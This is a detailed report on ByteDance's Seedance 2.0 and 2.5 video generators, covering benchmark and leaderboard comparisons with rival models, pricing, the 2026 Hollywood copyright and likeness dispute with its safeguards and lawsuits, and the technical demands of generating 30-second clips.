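ByteDance could include fewer rivals in the reference-to-video test. It compared Seedance 2.0 mainly with two other Kling models, Kling 3 Omni and Kling O1, and with Vidu Q2 Pro from the Chinese company ShengShu. Of the 22 combinations of task and input that ByteDance listed, Seedance 2.0 supported 20, Vidu Q2 Pro 13, Kling O1 ten and Kling 3 Omni nine. Because ByteDance drew up the list, the count partly reflects which tasks it had chosen to build.

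In the table below, "task" is a score from 1 to 3 for carrying out the requested operation. "Likeness" is a score from 1 to 5 for how closely the result matches the reference.

| Reference task | Seedance 2.0: task | Likeness | Best rival | Rival: task | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject from an image | 2.80 | 3.18 | Kling O1 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Subject from a video | 2.95 | 3.35 | Kling 3 Omni | 2.67 | 2.50 |
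| Subject from image and audio | 2.29 | 2.37 | Kling 3 Omni | 2.11 | 2.05 |
| Movement | 2.60 | 2.64 | Kling 3 Omni | 2.20 | 1.97 |
| Style | 2.57 | 2.37 | Vidu Q2 Pro | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Editing | 2.20 | 3.79 | Kling O1 | 2.29 | 3.03 |
| Extension | 1.93 | 3.28 | Veo 3.1 | 2.78 | 3.44 |

Seedance 2.0 was good at copying a person or object. It also led in copying movement and style, but its likeness scores for these were below 3, the level ByteDance counts as usable elsewhere in the test. A user who supplied a dance video could not rely on getting the same dance back. The model also fell short when combining a face from an image with a voice from an audio file, and the only other model that could attempt this was Kling 3 Omni. These were still the best results available in early 2026.

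There was also a trade-off between movement and faithfulness to a starting picture. When users supplied both a first frame and a movement to copy, Kling 3 Omni scored 4.31 for preserving the frame and Seedance 2.0 scored 2.71. According to ByteDance, Kling keeps the frame nearly unchanged but its video then moves less convincingly, while Seedance makes livelier video but alters the frame more. Kling could well be the better choice for an advertisement that opens on a product photo.

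Editing results were close. Kling O1 carried out slightly more of the requested edits, while Seedance was better at leaving the rest of the video unchanged, scoring 3.75 on that measure against 3.09 for Kling 3 Omni, the next best. All the models sometimes failed to follow an instruction or changed something they should have kept.

### Extension, the weakest task

Seedance 2.0 did worst at extending videos. Only 32% of its attempts earned full marks for carrying out the task, compared with 89% for Veo 3.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Seedance accepts any uploaded video, while Veo extends only clips it generated itself, which should be easier to continue. Veo's 89% may also come from a small sample, since eight successes in nine attempts would produce it. Even so, Seedance's task score of 1.93 out of 3 is poor, and this mattered because users had to combine several clips to make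 a scene longer than 15 seconds.

ByteDance scored "continuation" separately from extension, apparently to distinguish carrying on a story from adding footage that joins seamlessly. Seedance 2.0 did much better at continuation, scoring 2.88 for the task and 3.18 for likeness. None of its rivals offered continuation. The model could follow a long plot into a new clip, but colours sometimes shifted, and characters went missing or appeared twice.

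At launch, ByteDance had already acknowledged several of these problems: unstable detail, occasional distorted sound, inconsistency in scenes with several subjects, inaccurate lettering and difficulty with complex edits. In its April report, it also listed slight deformations, implausible motion in unusual cases and visual noise. These admissions are more useful than the report's opening summary, where ByteDance says the model leads in every dimension of every task. That is true of the averages but not of extension or editing.

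### First on both Arena boards

Outside voters also ranked Seedance 2.0 first in the two tasks they could judge. Arena (2026) had not listed the model on 6 March, when a Google model led the text-to-video board with 1381 points and ByteDance's best entry was 13th with 1255. The top ten models were within 40 points of one another. By 8 April, Seedance 2.0 had joined the board and led it with 1450 points (±15) from 2,702 votes, 79 points ahead of Veo 3.1 in second place. At that gap, viewers should prefer Seedance 2.0 to Veo 3.1 about 61% of the time.

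It also led the image-to-video board, with 1449 points (±11). Grok Imagine Video, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was second, 29 points behind. That gap corresponds to a 54 to 46 split. Arena marked both of Seedance's scores as preliminary.

The next four models on the text-to-video board, Sora 2 Pro and three versions of Veo 3.1, also generate sound, so sound alone cannot explain Seedance's lead there. Sharpness does not explain it either, because Seedance competed at 720p and the second-place Veo model at 1080p. ByteDance concludes that viewers care more about motion and coherence than about resolution. That is plausible, but the votes do not separate those qualities from others such as sound. On both boards, Arena's range of possible ranks for Seedance includes only first place. This range reflects only the margins of error, although ByteDance treats it as a sign of strength across different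 qualities.

Seedance 2.0's lead over ByteDance's own earlier models was larger still. On the board that Arena (2026) published on 12 May, it was 199 points above ByteDance's next-best entry, which implies it would win about 76% of votes between the two. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* put it 211 points above Seedance 1.5 pro, which implies 77%. The two organisations use different prompts and voters, so their similar results are good evidence that the gains in ByteDance's own test were real.

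ByteDance's reference-to-video figures have no such check.

### HappyHorse-1.0

Seedance 2.0 held a clear lead for only days. In early April a model called HappyHorse-1.0 appeared at the top of several rankings without a named developer. Alibaba confirmed on 10 April that the model was its own, according to TechNode's *Alibaba confirms HappyHorse belongs to its ATH unit* (2026). HappyHorse came from an innovation team in Alibaba Token Hub, a business group Alibaba had formed in March. The model was still in closed beta testing, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026), so voters could compare its clips before most people could use it.

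ByteDance did not include HappyHorse in its April evaluation, so Seedance's wide leads there don't show how it compares with that model. The leaderboards ranked the two models differently. Later in April, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that Seedance was ahead on both Arena boards, by 16 points in text-to-video and 10 in image-to-video. On Artificial Analysis, HappyHorse led three of the four boards, and Seedance led the fourth, image-to-video with sound, by 1182 to 1168.

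More votes made the Arena ranking clearer. On 12 May, Seedance had 1457 points in text-to-video and HappyHorse had 1435, each plus or minus nine. These ranges do not overlap, so Seedance's lead was probably real, but with a 22-point gap HappyHorse should still win about 47% of direct comparisons.

Sound probably accounts for much of the disagreement. On Artificial Analysis' text-to-video board without sound, HappyHorse led Seedance by 1357 to 1273 in mid-June, which implies that viewers preferred its silent clips about 62% of the time. On the board with sound, the two models tied at 1211. HappyHorse seems to have made better pictures and Seedance better sound. The boards use different scales, but the gaps between the two models can be compared if the prompts and voters were similar.

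In *Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Viral AI Video Model HappyHorse* (Lv and Chen, 2026), the investor Xie Siyuan argues that the leading video generators are becoming more alike, so competition now depends on computing power, data and the ability to keep improving. Xie expects ByteDance and Kuaishou to keep an edge because their platforms hold so much video. The June scores only partly support the claim that the models are becoming more alike. Seedance and HappyHorse were level on the leaderboard for video with sound, but third-placed Kling 3.0 Omni was 112 points behind, a gap that should give either leader about 66% of the votes against it. Alibaba's success is also some evidence against Xie's expectation about ByteDance and Kuaishou, since Xie did not name Alibaba among the companies with that advantage.

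### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI left the market during the same months. On 24 March it announced that it would shut down its Sora video app, website and API. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and the API followed on 24 September.

Cost seems to have been the main reason. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products. The Sora researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora lost roughly $1 million a day and that its daily users fell from a peak of about a million to less than half that. Before the announcement, OpenAI had reportedly given Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products.

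Better videos from Seedance do not explain Sora's exit. The same article places Sora 2 Pro 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video board, but it was fourth on Arena on 8 April, with 1364 points, seven fewer than the Veo model in second place. OpenAI could not make Sora profitable even though it ranked near the top with the public.

Sora's closure also removed one of the few ways to get longer clips. Subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan could use Sora 2 Pro to make 1080p videos of up to 25 seconds, ten seconds more than Seedance 2.0 allows.

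### Fast and Mini

ByteDance dealt with the cost of video partly by offering cheaper versions. One of these, Seedance 2.0 Fast, was available by April. Such variants usually trade some quality for speed, but ByteDance published no separate scores for Fast. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives prices of $0.30 per second of 720p video with sound for the standard model and $0.24 for Fast. A 15-second clip cost $4.50 with the standard model and $3.60 with Fast.

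Seedance 2.0 Mini followed in mid-June. *What Is Seedance 2.0 Mini?*, from Atlas Cloud, which resells access to the model, puts it at about half the price of the standard version and twice the speed of Fast. At that price, a 15-second clip would cost around $2.25. The advertising platform AdGreetz gives a similar price in *Seedance 2.0 Mini*, less than two-thirds of what Fast costs. Mini keeps the 4-to-15-second range, both resolutions and native audio, but on AdGreetz it has no text-to-video mode, so users have to start from an image or other reference files.

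## February to December 2026: the dispute over copyright and real people's likenesses

Hollywood's dispute with ByteDance began within days of Seedance 2.0's release in China. The dispute delayed the model's release elsewhere and led ByteDance to restrict the use of famous characters and real faces. Many of these restrictions also apply to Seedance 2.5.

### The clips and the letters

On 11 February 2026, the film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip on X in which Tom Cruise fights Brad Pitt. Robinson said in the post, which appears in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), that the clip took a two-line prompt. Other users made clips that turned the characters of *Friends* into otters or showed Will Smith fighting a spaghetti monster. Some clips drew millions of views, according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement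 claims* (2026). Rhett Reese, who co-wrote *Deadpool & Wolverine*, wrote "It's likely over for us" after seeing the Cruise and Pitt fight.

The software developer Aron Peterson questioned whether two lines of text were enough to produce the clip. He asked whether the model had also worked from footage of real people fighting, since ByteDance's own examples included a fight that stuntmen had performed in front of a green screen. This is possible, because Seedance 2.0 can copy movement from a video. It would make the clip less impressive technically, but would matter little to Cruise and Pitt, because the clip shows their faces either way.

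The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, responded on 12 February. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused Seedance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day. He also said the service had no meaningful safeguards and told ByteDance to stop immediately (Mann, 2026, *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*).

Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter the next day. Its lawyer, David Singer, called the videos a "virtual smash-and-grab" of Disney's property and listed examples with Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu from *Star Wars* and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy* (quoted in Currier, 2026). Paramount Skydance then sent a letter about *Star Trek*, *South Park* and *Dora the Explorer*. Netflix accused ByteDance of wilful infringement and called the model a "piracy engine" (Jungco, Abdullahi and Ofonagoro,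 2026).

On 16 February ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property rights and had heard the concerns. It promised to block famous characters and deepfakes of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026). The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), which advises businesses, noted that ByteDance did not explain what it would change and that the MPA wanted measures it could verify.

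The MPA then sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter on 20 February, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". The letter was the MPA's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

On 16 March, two US senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Peter Welch, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. They called Seedance the most glaring case of copyright infringement by a ByteDance product so far and told Liang to shut it down until it had meaningful safeguards. The senators could not order a shutdown themselves, but ByteDance had good reason to take them seriously because a law Congress passed in 2024 had already forced it to give up majority ownership of TikTok's American business.

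### Training, characters and faces

The complaints about Seedance raise three legal questions: whether ByteDance could copy films to train the model, whether the model may produce characters someone else owns, and whether it may imitate real people. ByteDance could win on one and lose on another.

To train a video model, a company has to copy videos onto its computers. In the United States, copying a protected work without permission is an infringement unless an exception applies. The most important exception is fair use. Courts consider factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Disney alleges that ByteDance developed Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney's works (Çıtak, 2026, *Why Disney is at war with TikTok's owner over stolen AI characters*).

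Outsiders cannot check this while ByteDance keeps the training data of Seedance 2.0 secret. Even the "public" sources that ByteDance named for version 1.0 may be under copyright. A film trailer on YouTube is public, but the studio still owns it. If Seedance generates a convincing Darth Vader from a text prompt, its training data almost certainly included pictures of him, which could have come from a pirated film, a trailer or a fan's home video. Where ByteDance trained the model could also matter, because American copyright law generally covers only copying that happens in the United States.

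The second question is about the model's output. Copyright protects distinctive characters as well as films, so a new scene with Spider-Man can infringe Disney's rights even if it copies no shots from a Marvel film. It is difficult to decide who is responsible, because a user chose the character and ByteDance's model drew it. In its letter, the MPA blamed ByteDance, arguing that the company had trained the model without consent, released it without guardrails and "by its own conduct" copied and distributed the studios' work, according to an article carried by ArcaMax. Filters that block famous characters weaken this complaint, but they cannot undo any copying during training.

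Copyright does not protect faces or voices. In the United States, people can object to the commercial use of their likeness mainly under state laws, and this right belongs to the performer rather than the studio. The most famous Seedance clip, a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, is therefore a poor example of copyright infringement. The actors could have grounds to complain about the use of their faces, but such a fight need not contain any character or scene that a studio owns.

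The European Commission's IP Helpdesk reported that performers had also raised concerns about tools like Seedance. Their interests only partly overlap with the studios'. If a studio gave ByteDance permission to use its superheroes, the actors who play them would still have to protect their own faces. Luke Arrigoni said that ByteDance had treated human creativity as "raw material rather than protected work". He runs Loti AI, which sells likeness protection, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

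ByteDance's public replies were about safeguards. They did not include a legal defence of how it had trained Seedance.

### A warmer reception in China

Film-makers in China were generally more positive. Jia Zhangke, one of the country's best-known directors, posted a video that remade classic scenes from his own films and said he had made it with the Doubao chatbot. His situation differed from that of the Hollywood studios, whose films strangers were reworking.

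Cost is a large part of the appeal. TMTPost's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*, from November 2026, opens with the television drama *Ruyi's Royal Love in the Palace*, which began filming in 2016 and had a budget of 300 million yuan, a crew of 600 and a 264-day shoot. It contrasts this with a mother in 2026 who makes an AI short drama alone at her computer after putting her child to bed. People like her can invent their own characters, so a filter that blocks Spider-Man hardly limits them.

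However, cheap competition threatens China's big streaming companies even if nobody copies their shows. The article's title means "Seedance is killing the iQiyis", a reference to iQiyi, one of these companies.

### The delayed release outside China

In March, news reports suggested that the backlash had led ByteDance to pause the global launch of Seedance 2.0, according to Black Belt News Network. CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) also attributes the delay to the copyright dispute. A shortage of computing power may have contributed, as Chinese users were already queuing for hours.

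CapCut first released Seedance 2.0 to some of its paying users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. It added more countries in South America, Africa, the Middle East and Europe in late March, Japan on 31 March, and the United States on 7 April, about two months after the Chinese release. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives these dates and sets out the restrictions.

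Users could not make videos from images or footage containing real faces. CapCut also used software to block the unauthorised use of intellectual property and said it would work with rightsholders to improve the software. It checked prompts and uploaded files against its rules and reviewed each finished clip before showing it to the user. Before the launch, an outside company tested the model by looking for ways to make it break the rules.

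The ban on real faces applied only to uploaded files. If Robinson really used only a two-line prompt, it would not have stopped the Cruise and Pitt clip. The checks on prompts and finished clips matter more in such cases, but they are harder to get right because the software has to recognise a face or character the model has drawn.

CapCut marked each clip in three ways to help people identify it later:

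- A visible label tells viewers that AI made the clip.
- C2PA Content Credentials are a signed record, attached to the file, of how someone made it. Other platforms can read this record, but it is of no use if a site removes it when it saves the video.
- An invisible watermark is a hidden signal that CapCut can use to recognise a clip, even after someone has altered it or shared it on another platform.

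These marks make an infringing video easier to trace and take down, but they do not prevent anyone from making one, so they help studios and performers only after the video has started to spread.

The Next Web (2026) called the new safeguards substantive, "at least on paper". It pointed out that the filters were meant to stop the characters the MPA had complained about, such as Shrek, SpongeBob and Deadpool. CapCut did not publish figures on how often the filters caught such characters or mistakenly blocked harmless videos.

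### The August agreement

ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August 2026, a little over two weeks after the launch of Seedance 2.5. According to IIPLA, it was the MPA's first formal agreement with an AI company. The memorandum covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream on services including CapCut, Dreamina, TikTok and the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States. In the announcement, ByteDance and the MPA did not name any of ByteDance's services for the Chinese market, but they said the list was incomplete and referred to protecting films and programmes worldwide.

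The two sides had been talking since shortly after the February letter. Rivkin said in the announcement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), that these talks had led to "meaningful guardrails". The announcement also says that Seedance 2.5 made further advances in protecting intellectual property. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that ByteDance said much the same about its newer models.

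The MPA's praise is more credible than ByteDance's because in February the MPA accused the company of having no meaningful safeguards. Still, both sides wanted to present the agreement as a success, and the announcement includes no test results.

The terms are also unclear. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* says the two sides did not readily share specific details. It describes the memorandum as a framework for how the models can "pull from" existing films and programmes, which makes it sound like a licence. The announcement mentions only guardrails and further cooperation. It does not mention payment to the studios, permission to train on their films, a promise not to sue, or actors' faces and voices.

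eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) called the agreement "an unlikely AI truce". That is a fair description, since the two sides agreed on how to limit what the models produce but did not publicly settle whether ByteDance was allowed to train them on the studios' films.

### In court

By early December 2026, no studio was publicly known to have sued ByteDance over Seedance or licensed its characters for use in it. The talks with the MPA are a more likely reason for the lack of lawsuits than a new reluctance among rightsholders to sue AI companies. Rightsholders filed eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

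The closest guide to how a studio's case might go is a lawsuit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo video generator. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued two companies that operate under the MiniMax name, one based in Shanghai and the other in Singapore. The judge denied the companies' request to dismiss the case, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains.

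The judge held that an American court could hear claims against both companies. ByteDance has an American subsidiary, so it would probably find it at least as hard to avoid an American court. The judge also found the studios' claims about both training and output plausible, including the claim of "near perfect likenesses" of their characters. At this stage, a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the conduct described would break the law. The ruling therefore lets the studios continue their case but does not decide whether MiniMax infringed their copyright.

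ByteDance faces a lawsuit over training data, brought by YouTubers rather than film studios. The plaintiffs allege that ByteDance took millions of YouTube videos without permission to train its video generators. ByteDance's motion to dismiss (2026) lists them as Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics, who want to represent other creators in the same position. The case dates from 2025, before Seedance 2.0 existed.

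On 2 October 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The claim relies on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, as the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World explains. This section forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work.

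The case is therefore mainly about how ByteDance obtained the videos. The creators do not have to show that a ByteDance model reproduces their work, which would be difficult for work without a character as recognisable as Darth Vader. Another judge let a similar claim against Apple go ahead.

It is uncertain how much the case will reveal about Seedance. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names MagicVideo, another ByteDance video generator, as an example of the models involved. But if the case continues, the creators can ask for internal documents, which could show how ByteDance collects video more generally.

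### What applies to Seedance 2.5

ByteDance did not mention copyright or real faces in its launch post for Seedance 2.5, but CapCut described its safeguards on the same day, in *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5 and Dola Seedream 5.0* (2026). Most of them are the same as for version 2.0:

| | Seedance 2.0 in CapCut | Seedance 2.5 in CapCut |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces in uploaded files | Blocked in the initial release | No general block mentioned, but users may not use a likeness without authorisation |
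| Protected characters | Filters, monitoring and user reports | Filters, monitoring and user reports |
| Marks on the clip | Visible label, C2PA record, invisible watermark | Visible label, C2PA record, invisible watermark |
| Users | Some paying users at first | Subscribers over 16 |
| Regions | Seven countries at first, United States from 7 April | Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America |

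The main difference is the rule on real faces. CapCut described the version 2.0 ban as part of the initial release, so it may have relaxed the ban since. The July announcement does not mention such a change, and a policy against unauthorised likenesses could still involve blocking most uploads that show a real person.

The rules are clearer for people who use Seedance through other companies' software. Cloudflare, which sells access to version 2.5, indicates that ByteDance's system can block images when it detects a face or a possible deepfake. The reseller APIYI describes the same treatment of faces for versions 2.0 and 2.5. An AI-generated character may also need approval before use if the system flags it as a possible real person. This can delay legitimate film-makers, but a looser check would let more real faces through.

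Real people can appear in videos if they verify their identity. ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, a guide for users of the ComfyUI video software, describes the process for version 2.0. The user uploads a portrait and receives a link from ByteDance. The person in the portrait opens the link and completes a liveness check, which confirms that a living person is in front of the camera. This takes less than a minute. ByteDance issues one code for the person and another for the image. When the user uploads a new picture with the person's code, ByteDance compares the face with the original and approves the picture if the faces match.

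The face check makes it much harder to put a stranger or a celebrity in a video without their knowledge, but it confirms only who the person is, not what they have agreed to. An actor might verify their face for one advertisement and later find it in another, because the user can reuse the code. The actor would need a contract to prevent that. The check covers only faces, but Seedance can also copy a voice from an audio file.

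Labels depend on the service, too. CapCut puts a visible label on its clips, but on Cloudflare the visible watermark is off by default. Viewers may therefore see no sign that AI made a clip unless the company that publishes it adds one.

CapCut's list of regions for Seedance 2.5 omits the United States, and CapCut's *Seedance 2.5 for Designer* lists the same regions in a later FAQ. CapCut does not explain the omission. The copyright dispute is an obvious possible reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the MPA had complained about both Seedance and Seedream, and CapCut offered Seedream 5.0 Pro to American subscribers on the day it announced Seedance 2.5. Video may carry more legal risk than still images, or ByteDance may have had commercial or technical reasons to wait.

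## June and July 2026: the announcement, the launch and the 30-second clip

ByteDance previewed Seedance 2.5 on 23 June 2026 at FORCE, a Volcano Engine conference in Beijing, and launched it on 31 July. The model supported 30-second clips and 50 reference files, as announced. But it launched several weeks later than early reports had suggested, and its resolution was much lower than some of them had predicted.

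### From preview to launch

Volcano Engine promised three improvements at the conference: 30 seconds of video in a single pass, up to 50 inputs at once, and edits that change part of the picture without disturbing the rest. It expected to launch the model in July, according to *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (心月, 2026). The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation* and The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* both gave the date as early July. Some business customers were already testing the model in June.

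| | June announcement and press reports | July launch |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July, or early July | 31 July |
| Single-pass length | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference files | Up to 50 | 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files |
| Resolution | Native 4K in some reports | Not in the launch post; 480p and 720p in the API in August |

ByteDance did not explain the wait. The model's API name, doubao-seedance-2-5-260628, appears to end in a date, 28 June 2026. If that is when ByteDance finalized this version, the model was ready for early July, and ByteDance spent the extra month on something else, such as safeguards or computing capacity.

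On launch day, people in China could use the model in Jimeng and Doubao. A report listed on DoNews' *Seedance2.5* page the day before said the API would follow in about a week. Dreamina (2026) promised its international subscribers access from the following week.

### 4K arrived in the autumn

The Next Web reported that Seedance 2.5 produces native 4K video with 10-bit colour. A 4K frame has 3840 by 2160 pixels, nine times as many as a 720p frame. Ten-bit colour has 1,024 levels each of red, green and blue instead of the usual 256, which makes gradual changes of colour, such as those in a sky, look smoother.

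The Decoder and 快科技's *字节Seedance 2.0支持原生4K直出* (2026) attributed both features to Seedance 2.0 instead. 快科技 reports that Volcano Engine opened a 4K API for the older model on the day of the conference. The Next Web probably mixed up two announcements from the same day.

ByteDance's launch post did not give a resolution. According to rgb.ir's *ByteDance Seedance 2.5*, the API documentation on 12 August allowed 480p and 720p for Seedance 2.5, but up to 4K for Seedance 2.0. Cloudflare and AdGreetz list the same two settings for the new model. The older model was therefore better for anyone who needed a sharp picture on a large screen. CapCut's page for designers advertises native 4K for 30-second clips, but API customers could not get that in August.

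By 28 August, the Seedance 2.5 API also offered 1080p, according to APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 is live* (2026). On 23 October, Volcano Engine released Seedance 2.5 4K to a few business customers (凤凰网科技's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026)). About 20 studios and directors had access, and one of their projects was due on satellite television as early as November, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Volcano Engine opened the 4K API to everyone on 16 November (凤凰网科技's *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026)), and by 18 November Jimeng also had a 4K option.

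Volcano Engine says it gave the 4K version special training on facial expressions, small movements and fine detail, and calls it the strongest model of the 2.5 generation. It therefore differs from the July model in more than resolution, so results from August may not apply to it.

The 4K version has a draft mode, which makes a cheap 480p preview and turns it into a finished video once the user approves it. 爱范儿's *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026) recommends this mode to anyone on a tight budget, since clients may ask for many rounds of changes. The process resembles Seedance 1.0's, in which a refiner enlarged a 480p clip, but ByteDance has not said whether the new version works this way. If it does, "native 4K" means only that the user doesn't need a separate tool to enlarge the video.

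### Why separately made pieces drift

Before models could make 30 seconds in one pass, users had to join shorter clips. *Long-form and extension with Seedance 2.5*, a guide from Runware, which resells the model, says the joined clips usually didn't match. For example, the light turned from warm in the first clip to cool by the fourth, and one man in a suit came out looking like six men in slightly different suits.

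This happens because each clip starts from fresh noise. A prompt such as "a woman in a light jacket" fits thousands of women and jackets, and each run can produce a different combination. Starting each clip from the last frame of the previous one helps, but that frame shows only one side of the jacket and does not show how fast the camera is moving. It also contains no sound, so the voice can change in the next clip.

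In a single pass, the network works on the whole clip together, and attention can connect the woman's jacket in the last second with the same jacket in the first. The difficulty is the amount of computation. Assume that Seedance 2.5 compresses video as Seedance 1.0 did and runs at 720p and 24 frames a second:

| Length | Slices | Tokens | Pairs in each layer under full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
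| 5 seconds | 31 | 111,600 | 12 billion |
| 15 seconds | 91 | 327,600 | 107 billion |
| 30 seconds | 181 | 651,600 | 425 billion |

Going from 15 to 30 seconds doubles the number of tokens and nearly quadruples the number of token pairs. The less compute-intensive layers in Seedance 1.0 would only partly avoid this increase. A spatial layer looks at one slice at a time, so its work would just double, from about 1.2 to 2.3 billion pairs. Temporal layers, which are needed to keep a face the same throughout the clip, connect the same window across all slices. With 12 windows to a slice, a temporal layer's work would still nearly quadruple, from about 9 to 35 billion pairs.

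Length also trades off against resolution. A slice at 1080p has 2.25 times as many tokens as one at 720p, so a 30-second clip at 720p has about as many tokens as a 13-second clip at 1080p. That may be why ByteDance launched the model at 720p. At 4K, a 30-second clip would have almost 5.9 million tokens, and full attention would compare about 34 trillion pairs of tokens in every layer.

ByteDance has not published how Seedance 2.5 copes with this, and by early December 2026 it had released no technical report on the model. *Beyond Coherence* (2026), a research paper on video editing, cites ByteDance's report for Seedance 2.0 but only the model's name for version 2.5. ByteDance could be using sparser attention, stronger compression, a small first version that a refiner then improves, or a combination of these.

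Prices are weak evidence about whether Seedance 2.5 uses full attention. APIYI measured $0.90 for five seconds at 720p and $5.37 for 30 seconds, so the price rose almost exactly in proportion to length. If ByteDance used full attention and charged for the computation, the longer clip should have cost far more. But ByteDance may charge by the second and accept a lower margin on long clips.

The training data must have changed as well. ByteDance cut the training videos for Seedance 1.0 into clips of at most 12 seconds, too short to contain a 30-second story. It has not said how long the clips for version 2.5 were or how it captioned them.

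Generating a clip in a single pass reduces drift but doesn't rule it out. Runware advises users to end a long prompt with a line on what should stay constant, such as the light or the pace of the camera, because small changes can add up over 30 seconds. Cuts are another weak point. *CAST-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-shot clips with sound, found that Seedance 2.0's score fell from 78.03 with one shot to 69.97 with nine, while Kling 3.0's fell from 68.74 to 53.37. Both models' scores dropped most between one shot and two. The comparison did not include version 2.5, but the problem matters more in longer clips because they have room for more cuts.

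Other models soon matched Seedance 2.5's 30-second clip length. By September, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 could also make clips of up to 30 seconds with sound, according to *OmniVChat* (2026). By December, so could Kling 4.0, according to Runware.

### From the dressing room to the arena

ByteDance's main example of a 30-second story is a singer on her way to the stage. The prompt is text only and asks for one continuous shot:

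1. The camera pushes through a gap in a red curtain into a dressing room. The singer has her back to the camera and is adjusting her earpiece. A staff member tells her it is time to go on, and she turns round and starts to sing.
2. The camera backs away in front of her as she walks through a dim corridor. She meets her dancers, and someone hands her a microphone.
3. She steps onto the stage with the dancers. The camera circles to the back and reveals the screens, spotlights and shiny floor.
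4. The camera pulls out to show the whole arena and the cheering crowd.

Each setting lasts seven or eight seconds on average, about as long as a whole clip from Veo 3.1. Making the same shot from eight-second clips would take four of them, and the joins would be hard to hide because the shot has no cuts.

The prompt describes the singer only as young and female, so the model has to generate her face, hair and clothes in the first few seconds and keep them the same through three changes of lighting. It also has to keep the microphone in her hand once she has it. The song is probably the best argument for generating the clip in a single pass, since it starts in the dressing room and continues on stage, and listeners would notice if the voice or the beat changed halfway. The end of the clip is easier than it looks, because the singer is too small for anyone to check her face once the camera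 has pulled back to show the arena.

ByteDance chose this example and didn't say how many attempts it took. It is good evidence that the model can make such a clip, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

Runware suggests dividing a 30-second clip into three parts of about ten seconds each. Without timings in the prompt, according to its guide, the model tends to spend too long on the opening, perhaps 18 seconds, and rush the rest. ByteDance's singer prompt has no timings, so they are not always necessary. Users can choose a shorter clip, down to four seconds. If they don't set a length in the API, the model sets one, which was ten seconds in APIYI's test.

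### Several minutes, one extension at a time

To make a video longer than 30 seconds, users have to extend a clip. ByteDance's example continues a video set on an underground train. A boy runs down the carriage with a football, and when the train stops, he dashes out with a man chasing him. They cross the platform and run into the street, startling passers-by. The man catches the boy, who looks up with a hurt expression. The man's anger fades, and he pats the boy on the head with a helpless smile.

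The prompt asks for another 30 seconds with the same people, setting, style and sound effects. The model receives the original video as a reference, rather than only its last frame, so it can take the boy's clothes and the noise of the train from any part of the video. The carriage soon disappears from view, though, and the platform and street are new, so the example mostly tests whether the two people stay the same. Their faces matter most at the end, when the story depends on their expressions.

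ByteDance's claim that extension lets users produce videos of several minutes "at once" is misleading, because each extension is a separate run of the model. Runway, an American video company that offers the model, explains in its help page *Creating with Seedance 2.5* that extending a 30-second video by five seconds returns a five-second clip, which the user has to join to the original.

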